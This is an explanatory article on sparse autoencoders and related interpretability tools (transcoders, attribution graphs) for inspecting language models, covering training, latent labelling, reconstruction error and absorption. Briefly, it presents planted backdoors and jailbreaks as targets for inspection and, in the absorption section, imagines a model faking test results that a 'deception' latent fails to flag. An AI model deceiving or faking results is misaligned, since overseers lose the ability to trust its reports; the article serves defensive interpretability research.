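# Sparse autoencoders and feature-level analysis for inspecting deployed language models

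## What there is to inspect inside a deployed model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a large language model as a short list of active units, many of which people can name. Researchers and model makers use these units to look for things that a model's answers may not reveal, such as a shortcut it learned in training or a behaviour that someone planted in it. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. This field is needed because developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

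### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention block carries information from one token to another, and the MLP works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers into a probability for every possible next token.

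An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Blocks do not overwrite it. Each block reads the current list, computes an update and adds the update on:

new activation = old activation + block(old activation)

An attention block also reads the lists of other tokens. The running total is called the *residual stream*. This view of the transformer goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Later blocks get the results of earlier blocks from the stream, so it is an obvious place to look. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced some of this communication and found that the models wrote features into small subspaces of the stream, where later layers read them.

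Inside an MLP, the model computes another list and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, for example one that sets negative values to zero. Each entry is a *neuron*. Because the function acts on neurons one at a time, there is a reason for training to line up meaningful properties with individual neurons. No such reason applies to the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could rotate all the stream's coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. It can therefore make sense to ask what a neuron means, but there is no special reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything.

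### Why single neurons often looked unreadable

Early interpretability work examined individual neurons, and some were easy to interpret, such as the curve detectors in image models. Neurons in language models were harder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called *polysemantic*, and an inspector learns very little from seeing it fire. According to the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, but these captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons (under 2%). Attention heads, the separate units of an attention block, are also polysemantic.

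According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these directions causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others. If each feature is rarely active, though, few are active together, and the model can filter out most of the interference.

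Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in toy networks in 2022. They gave a tiny network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones, each in its own direction, and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning that each feature was absent four times out of five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

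Superposition also cannot fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without it, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common features, A to D, each indicating a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. The group therefore stopped trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and began decomposing the activations of trained models instead. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Language Model Circuits Are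 Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

### Features, latents and three basic tools

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents internally. Elhage and colleagues considered three versions of this loose definition and committed to none. The first counts any function of the input, but then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would be as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude any property that a protein-folding model may represent but its users do not yet understand. The third, which they used as a working definition, counts properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this version is slightly circular.

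Most work on SAEs adds the assumption that features are directions. An activation x is then approximately a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is a number, zero or greater, that measures how strongly that feature is present. Only a few of the f's should be nonzero on any one token. An SAE estimates the d's and f's by learning to rebuild activations from a few active units.

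A *latent* is one unit of the SAE. Its encoder part determines when it fires, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstructed activation. People or language models then write a short label for it. Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that each latent encodes a concept the model uses. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses "feature" for the concept that the model operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode it. Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

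Three other tools come up throughout the literature.

- A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations with labelled examples, for instance to tell positive from negative reviews. It shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.
- *Steering* means adding or removing a direction in the activations while the model runs. The researcher then looks at how the output changes.
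- *Ablation* means switching off a latent, neuron or direction. Whatever the model can no longer do gives a clue to what that part was for.

### Access, and what inspection could add to testing

Here, "deployed model" means either a laboratory's own production model, which the laboratory can examine before and after release, or a model that an application developer runs on their own machines or rents from a provider.

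*White-box access* means being able to read a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) contrasts it with black-box access, where one can only send inputs and study the outputs, and with levels of access in between. A laboratory has white-box access to its own model, and so does a developer who has downloaded the weights. A developer who rents a model through an ordinary text interface does not, and cannot run an SAE on it unless the provider exposes the activations or does the analysis. The paper describes a possible compromise, in which outsiders run white-box tools on the provider's servers without being able to copy the model.

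Inspecting a model's internals might reveal a shortcut before any input exposes it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A test set full of anglers' photographs would not reveal this, because the shortcut gives the right answer on every picture. Language models accept so many inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the usual output tests can miss jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).

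Inspection could also reveal the cause of a failure. A developer can train on the failing examples from an output test, but this may leave the underlying problem in place. Asking the model for its reasons is also unreliable, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers. If an inspector can trace the fault to a particular internal representation, the developer has something more specific to fix.

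Casper and colleagues also imagine an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could predict from the activations whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample chats. This condition is hard to meet, because a model will probably represent such a statement somewhere even if the statement doesn't affect its answers.

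*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because output tests reflect how the system behaves in practice. No internal method shares this advantage, since a finding about a latent needs further argument before it supports a conclusion about behaviour.

### Four claims about a latent

That further argument often goes wrong because "the SAE found a sentiment feature" can mean four things. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinctions in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, and ask for different evidence for each meaning.

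| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE recovers the model's real features | Synthetic activations built from known features | Accurate reconstruction of activations |
| The label predicts when the latent fires | Unseen text, including near misses and counterexamples | A handful of strongly activating examples |
| The latent takes part in the computation | Edits to the running model, with controls for damage and for other routes | Activity that merely accompanies the behaviour |
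| Using the latent helps with a task | Results on new data against a good simpler method | A few selected successes |

Suppose a model sorts customer reviews and an SAE yields a latent labeled "positive sentiment". The latent might match a direction the model really uses to represent approval, even if the label is wrong, the model sorts reviews on some other basis, and an ordinary probe would serve the developer just as well. In that case, only the claim that the SAE recovered a real feature would be true. That claim is also the hardest to check, because a real model comes with no list of its features. Bolik and colleagues found that when two known features appeared together in synthetic data, wide enough SAEs activated close to the combined set of latents that each feature activated alone. This pattern did not hold on real text. When they put adjectives such as "yellow" before a noun such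 as "shovel", some of the latents that had fired on the plain noun stopped firing. The dictionary may be at fault, or the model may represent a yellow shovel as something other than yellow plus shovel, and it is hard to tell which outside synthetic data.

A latent can have an accurate label but little influence on what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives examples from Google's Gemma 2 models. One latent fired reliably on the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school". Another latent pushed the model to write fluently about hair, but the tokens that activated it most strongly included none of the words it most promoted, such as "hair" and "hairs". Few of the sampled latents scored highly for both tracking the input and driving the output.

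The claim about computation predates SAEs. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a non-transformer language model on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit's value made the model write positive or negative reviews. Radford et al. concluded that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

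In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences rose from 91.76% to 91.87%. Classifiers trained on 100 random units also usually did better than one trained on the sentiment unit alone, so a lot of sentiment information was evidently in other units.

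This result is compatible with a recent ablation that seems to conflict with it. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing a sentiment axis from three language models reduced a classifier's accuracy by 5 to 37 percentage points, while removing random directions of equal size reduced it by at most 0.88. That classifier was trained on intact activations and was not retrained after the ablation, so it could not switch to other sources of the same information, as the retrained classifier could. Both experiments measure what an added classifier depends on, and the language model's own judgement may depend on something else. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tests that judgement more directly, because the model itself did the classifying. Ablating one sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and nearly half of that loss came from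 the comma positions alone, where the model had stored a summary of the sentiment so far.

Even a successful edit can mislead researchers about the mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example, adapted here to sentiment, of a model with three internal numbers whose output is the sum of the second and third. A positive review produces (2, 0, 1) and a negative one (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third number. If a researcher takes a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally and copies the positive review's value along it into the negative review, the result is (1, 1, 0), which also gives an output of 1. But the edit got its signal from the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and acted through the second, which is zero for both reviews. The third number never changed. The opposite error also happens. If a model computes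 sentiment by two routes, ablating one of them may change nothing, even though the model was using it.

A latent can be useful even when its label doesn't describe the concept it detects. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a latent that scored 0.989 at identifying concepts related to Italy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A developer could have built a good filter on that latent, but would not have found it by searching the labels for Italy.

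## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and its latents are named

Latents are learned in training and labeled in a separate step, so a latent that detects Italian topics well could still get a label about scientific authors. A researcher chooses a layer, collects activations from it, trains the SAE, labels the latents and checks how much the SAE has missed. The researcher then edits latents in the running model to see what they do.

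Two groups applied this method to language models in 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published their study of the MLP in a one-layer transformer. The idea of rebuilding a signal from a few entries in a learned dictionary is older, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to sparse coding research in the 1990s.

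### Choosing a layer and collecting activations

An SAE usually takes activations from one place in the model, either the residual stream or the output of a single MLP or attention block. A block's output shows only what that block contributed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features, but not so late that it was specialized for predicting the next token.

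Developers can also train SAEs on every layer, as the Qwen team did for seven of its open-weight models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Six of these are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. An application developer is more likely to run the assistant version, whose activations may differ from the ones the SAE was trained to rebuild.

The researcher then runs the model over a large body of text and saves the activations, without changing the model's weights. Each token normally gives one training example, although some SAEs are trained on averages over a whole turn of a conversation. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens, split into pieces of 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short for the most interesting behaviours to appear.

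Very large activations can dominate training, so Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length. The Qwen team removed the largest activations, which often came from the first token of a text.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an activation h into a list of latent values z:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

The decoder turns this list back into an approximate activation ĥ:

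ĥ = b + Dz

Here h is the x of the weighted sum in the previous section, z contains the f's, and the columns of D are the directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. Each latent has its own row of W, which measures how far the activation points in a particular direction. The offset c sets how strong this match must be before the latent fires, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The encoder subtracts the constant b and the decoder adds it back, so the latents only have to describe how activations differ from one another.

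An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. *Qwen-Scope* has 16 to 64 latents per dimension. The largest GPT-4 SAE had 16 million latents in total.

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make a loss as small as possible. In the 2023 papers, the loss was:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

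The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which grows with the total activity of the latents. Without it, the SAE could rebuild activations by mixing many latents at once, and no single latent would need to mean anything. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, a higher λ makes the latents sparser but loses more information from the activation. Training could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking all the latent values and lengthening the decoder directions to match. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length one.

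Neither term measures whether a latent makes sense to a person, so an SAE could have an ideal score without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a separate latent for each possible activation.

The encoder is also a fairly crude way to find the right latents. Even with a known dictionary, finding the sparsest combination that gives a particular activation is intractable in general, and slower algorithms can approximate it better than the encoder's single matrix multiplication. Bricken and colleagues chose the cruder method partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model could not access, whereas an SAE is built much like the model's own MLP layers.

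### A toy case in two dimensions

Suppose that activations have two dimensions and the SAE has three latents. The decoder directions have length one and are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If the encoder is the transpose of the decoder and has no offset, each latent's value is the dot product of the input with that latent's direction, or zero if the product is negative. Cunningham and colleagues tied their encoder to their decoder in this way but included an offset.

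| Input | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2d₁ | 0 |
| d₁ + d₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ | 0.25 |

The SAE reconstructs the first input exactly. For the second input it activates the right two latents, but the reconstruction is only half as long as it should be, because d₁ and d₂ point partly away from each other and each lowers the other's dot product with the input from 1 to 0.5. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix the second reconstruction but make the first twice as long as it should be.

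Another ambiguity remains whatever encoder is used. The three directions add up to zero, so d₁ + d₂ is the same vector as −d₃. A model might produce this vector by activating two features together or by using the negative of a single direction to represent something. The SAE can only represent it the first way, because its latents are never negative. Even then, the latent values are not unique, since adding the same amount to all three leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) both give d₁ + d₂. The sparsity term favours (1, 1, 0), but the model may not have computed the vector that way.

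### Five ways to limit the active latents

Researchers mainly want to limit *L0*, the number of latents active on a token. But L0 changes in jumps, and training by gradients needs a loss that changes smoothly. The L1 penalty is a smooth substitute with a side effect, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate with a single latent. If its correct value is 1 and λ is 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = ½. The right latent fires, but at half the right strength. This is *shrinkage*. (The halving in the toy case had a different cause, since that SAE had no penalty.)

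Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by keeping the same latents active and searching for the values that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's. Correcting the encoder's values closed only part of the gap to SAEs trained without the penalty, so L1 probably also affects which latents fire and which directions the SAE learns.

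*Gated SAEs* split the encoder into a gate, which determines whether a latent fires, and a second part, which estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Because the gate's yes-or-no output provides no gradient for training, the loss includes an extra term, or *auxiliary loss*, that measures how well the gate's raw values alone can reconstruct the activation. Gated SAEs require up to 50% more computation per training step, but they needed about half as many active latents for a similar quality of reconstruction.

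*JumpReLU SAEs* learn a threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. With an ordinary ReLU, training can remove weak false activations by lowering a latent's offset, but this also lowers all its true values. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained these SAEs with a penalty on L0 itself. Because L0 and the activation function both jump at the threshold, they estimated the gradient from values in a narrow window around it. Only those values would cross the threshold if it moved slightly.

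*TopK SAEs* need no sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher can choose L0 directly. Gao and colleagues used this method for GPT-4. The method's weakness is that it gives a token with little information as many latents as a complicated one.

*BatchTopK* relaxes this rule by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one of these SAEs had one active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, the SAE switches to a fixed threshold so that a token's latents don't depend on the other texts in the batch.

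| Type | Which latents stay active | Sparsity penalty | Shrinkage from L1 | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | All with a positive value | Sum of latent values | Yes | None |
| Gated | Those that pass the gate | Sum of the gate's positive values | Largely removed | Trains the gate |
| JumpReLU | Those above their own threshold | Number of active latents | No | None |
| TopK | The k largest on each token | None | No | Revives dead latents |
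| BatchTopK | The n × k largest in a batch | None | No | Revives dead latents |

On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs gave better reconstructions than gated ones at the same L0, and equal or slightly better ones than TopK. People found randomly chosen latents from all three about equally easy to interpret, so the newer designs have improved reconstruction more clearly than readability. BatchTopK beat TopK on both models that Bussmann and colleagues tried. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK always had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it disturbed the model's predictions less only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents per token. The effect of an error on predictions evidently depends less on its size than on whether it changes something the model uses.

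Both TopK designs remain in use. *Qwen-Scope* uses TopK with 50 or 100 active latents, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout.

### Dead latents

During training, some latents stop firing. A latent that never fires has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient and tends to stay dead. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They also cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which 12 million were alive.

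Bricken and colleagues checked for dead latents from time to time and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE rebuilt badly. Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary loss instead. They took the leftover error e = h − ĥ and had the dead latents with the largest values (usually 512 of them) produce a reconstruction ê of that error. The full loss was then:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

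with α usually 1/32. This gives dead latents a gradient again and trains them on whatever the live latents miss, at about 10% more computation. The group also started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. With both changes, only 7% of the latents in the largest GPT-4 SAE were dead. The same auxiliary loss appears in *Qwen-Scope*, where almost all the SAEs ended with a negligible number of dead latents, and in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data.

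### Labelling the latents

A newly trained latent has only a number. To name it, a researcher usually collects the passages on which it fires most strongly and looks for what they have in common. Because a dictionary can contain millions of latents, researchers normally use a language model to read the passages.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. They processed 1.7 million sentences with SmolLM2, a small open model, and kept the 16 contexts that most strongly activated each of 36,864 latents. They put double angle brackets around the token that activated the latent and asked GPT-5 mini for a short description of what the "neuron" captured.

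Some of the labels are clear, such as one for instructions like "click" in software guides. Another covers file extensions, the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", so either that latent has no single meaning or GPT-5 mini failed to find it. At least three labels mention double angle brackets as part of the pattern, apparently because GPT-5 mini treated the researchers' markings as part of the text.

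Labels therefore need testing. Cunningham and colleagues used a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons:

1. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes a description.
2. A language model uses only this description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on each token of other passages.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual values, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the description is no help.

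The published scores for the first five latents in one dictionary give a fairer picture than hand-picked examples. A label about the letter W scored 0.55, one about last names 0.33 and one about legal terms 0.19. The label "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than chance. On average, latents in the early layers scored far higher than random directions, the model's own coordinates and two standard statistical decompositions. This advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Latents in later layers may be harder to describe from input text because they often relate more to what the model will write next.

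The score can also reward labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well because it predicts every case in which the unit fires. It also wrongly predicts firing in many other cases, but passages chosen for strong activity contain few of these. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Gao and colleagues tried a kind of label that takes less compute to produce, a set of token patterns, and measured both false positives and missed activations. For one latent, 97% of the tokens that the patterns matched were correct, but the patterns found only 56% of the tokens on which it fired.

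Researchers can also label a latent by its effect on the output. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fired almost only on apostrophes. Ablating it lowered the score of "s" as the next token more than that of any other token, which suggests that the latent helps the model write words like "let's". Other latents handled the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". This is an example of *splitting*, in which several latents each cover part of one concept.

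A researcher investigating a particular behaviour can look for relevant latents without relying on their labels. The researcher collects one set of texts that show the behaviour and another set that do not, then looks for the latents whose average activity differs most between the two. *Qwen-Scope* describes this as one of the two main ways to find latents for steering. This method avoids errors in the labels, but the latents it finds may track something else that differs between the sets, such as topic or length.

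### How much a reconstruction loses

To see how much an SAE has missed, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. A common measure is *loss recovered*:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

Each L is the model's average prediction loss, first with the reconstructions, then with the original activations, and then with all the activations set to zero. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

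The largest GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2% on a measure that compares its reconstructions with a residual stream of all zeros. The score is high mainly because a model with a zeroed residual stream performs terribly, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues also found that a language model would need only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to predict text as well as GPT-4 did with the same SAE's reconstructions in place.

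OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), says that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of latents, and that many of the 16 million OpenAI already had were hard to interpret.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with a relative of the SAE, the cross-layer transcoder explained below. The resulting model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. This result is not directly comparable with the GPT-4 result because Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at a single layer, whereas here an error in one layer could grow in the next.

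A behaviour that occurs in one text out of a million has almost no effect on the average loss, so an SAE could fail to capture it and still score well.

### Editing a latent while keeping the error

The simplest edit is steering along one decoder direction d:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. In one example from the Qwen team, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by their activity on the faulty answer and found a very active one for Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English. In another example, strengthening a latent for classical Chinese changed the style of a story.

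Other edits set a latent to a particular value, such as zero or the value it has on a different text. If a researcher encodes the activation, changes z to z′ and passes the decoder's output on to the rest of the model, that output lacks everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The model's behavior would therefore change even if z′ were the same as z, and the researcher could not tell the effect of the edit from the effect of the reconstruction error.

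The solution is to put the error back. If e = h − (b + Dz) is the error, the edited activation is:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Now only the difference between the old latent values z and the new values z′ affects the model, so nothing changes if they are equal. Steering is the special case in which one latent rises or falls by α.

In the toy case, the SAE reconstructs the input d₁ + d₂ at half its length, so passing on the plain reconstruction would halve the activation even if no latent were edited. If a researcher changes the second latent from 0.5 to zero, the plain method gives 0.5d₁, which halves the first direction too. The error-preserving method gives d₁ + 0.5d₂, which leaves the first direction unchanged but removes only half of the second. Keeping the error preserves whatever the SAE missed, including any missed part of the concept the researcher wanted to remove. If an ablation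 has no effect, the model may still be using that part.

Cunningham and colleagues already used this kind of edit in 2023. They gave a model sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the earlier text showed that the next word should be "Bob". They then ran the model on a version with a different name and copied the changes in selected latents into the original run. They needed fewer changes to shift the model's prediction when they used SAE latents than when they used principal components, a standard statistical decomposition. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) treats the error as a separate component when it traces how latents affect one another. In that study, the error made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

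An edit that keeps the reconstruction error can still produce an activation unlike any the model would produce on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the edit with others of the same size and using replacement values that occur naturally in other texts.

### Transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. If a researcher trains one SAE on activations from before an MLP and another on activations from after it, the MLP's nonlinear function makes it hard to tell which earlier latents caused which later ones. Several related methods also use sparse latents but reconstruct something else.

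| Method | What it reads | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation at one point | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input to an MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | The MLP outputs at every layer, from latents at that layer and all earlier ones |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers, or from several models | All of those activations, from one shared set of latents |

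A *transcoder* imitates the MLP's work, so a researcher can put it in the MLP's place and follow signals from one latent to another. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. If aₖ is the list of latent values at layer k, the reconstructed MLP output at layer 3 is:

ŷ₃ = D₁→₃a₁ + D₂→₃a₂ + D₃→₃a₃

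This means the dictionary doesn't need a new latent at each layer for information that the model simply carries forward, so the resulting circuits are simpler. A *crosscoder* also spans layers, but it reconstructs activations rather than imitating MLPs. Researchers can train one on two versions of a model to look for latents present in only one version.

An *attribution graph* shows how a model arrived at its output on one particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it from a *local replacement model*, in which cross-layer transcoder latents take the place of the MLPs. They add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge from one latent to another has the strength:

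edge = activity of the first latent × weight between the two

For each latent, the incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold.

One of their prompts named a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and began its acronym with N. The model continued with "DAG". In the graph, paths ran from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promoted their first letters, and from there to latents that promoted "DAG" as a whole. The researchers named these last latents "say DAG", after their output rather than their input. The word "National" had little direct influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affected where the model directed its attention, which the graph does not show because it treats attention patterns as fixed. The graph also does not show where an error came from, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

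Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers remove the less important parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and a person has to group the latents and choose which paths to follow.

Before this pruning, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original only because the researchers add the errors back, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues changed latents in the original model and checked whether other latents and the output responded as the graph predicted. The responses generally matched the predictions in direction and pattern, with some exceptions. Other groups have since built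 versions for open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring latents, these groups have reproduced many of the original findings.

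## Theory and synthetic data: whether the latents are the model's own features

An attribution graph explains an answer in terms of latents, so it can mislead if the latents do not match the features the model uses. Training does not guarantee a match, because a wrong dictionary can sometimes reconstruct activations as well as the right one while using fewer active latents. To see when this happens, researchers generate artificial activations from features they have chosen and check whether an SAE finds those features. The true features of a real model are unknown, so researchers often train several SAEs on it and check whether the results agree.

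### Absorption

Suppose a model represents every animal with a direction a and adds a second direction d if the animal is a dog. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when present. A dog then gives the activation a + d, and any other animal gives a.

The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. On a dog, both latents have the value 1, so L0 and the total that the L1 penalty measures are both 2. But the SAE can instead learn a dog latent along (a + d)/√2, which also has length one. That latent alone, with the value √2, then gives a + d, which lowers L0 to 1 and the L1 total to √2.

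| Input | Separate latents | L0 | L1 | After merging | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another animal (a) | animal = 1 | 1 | 1 | animal = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A dog (a + d) | animal = 1, dog = 1 | 2 | 2 | dog = 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the merged one is sparser, so training favours it. The encoder can easily produce this merged version. If the animal latent has encoder direction a − d, its value is 1 on other animals and 1 − 1 = 0 on dogs. The animal latent's failure to activate on dogs is called *absorption*. Merging also helps a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, because it frees one of the k places for another latent.

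Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that it lowers the loss for a pair of features like these. The incentive is there from the start. If the dog latent takes over a share δ of the animal direction, the latent values on a dog add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. (In the published proof the total falls to 1, because the dog latent's direction can grow longer than one.)

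An inspector who looks at the texts on which the animal latent fires will see cats, horses and birds, which all support the label. The inspector goes wrong by concluding that a text mentions no animal because the latent does not fire on it. In a safety review, the general latent might stand for deception and the specific one for faked test results. The deception latent could then fail to fire on any faked result, and ablating it would not affect that kind of deception. The absence of firing is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, unless the inspector has checked the latent on many known cases of different kinds.

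Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in a toy SAE with four latents and four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature did not fire when both were present. If the strength of the general feature varied, its latent sometimes still fired in those cases, but at 0.22 instead of 1.

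Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a task with an obvious right answer, naming the first letter of a word. They trained probes for the 26 letters on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with the best latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes. The sparser SAEs had letter latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words, and the less sparse ones had the opposite problem.

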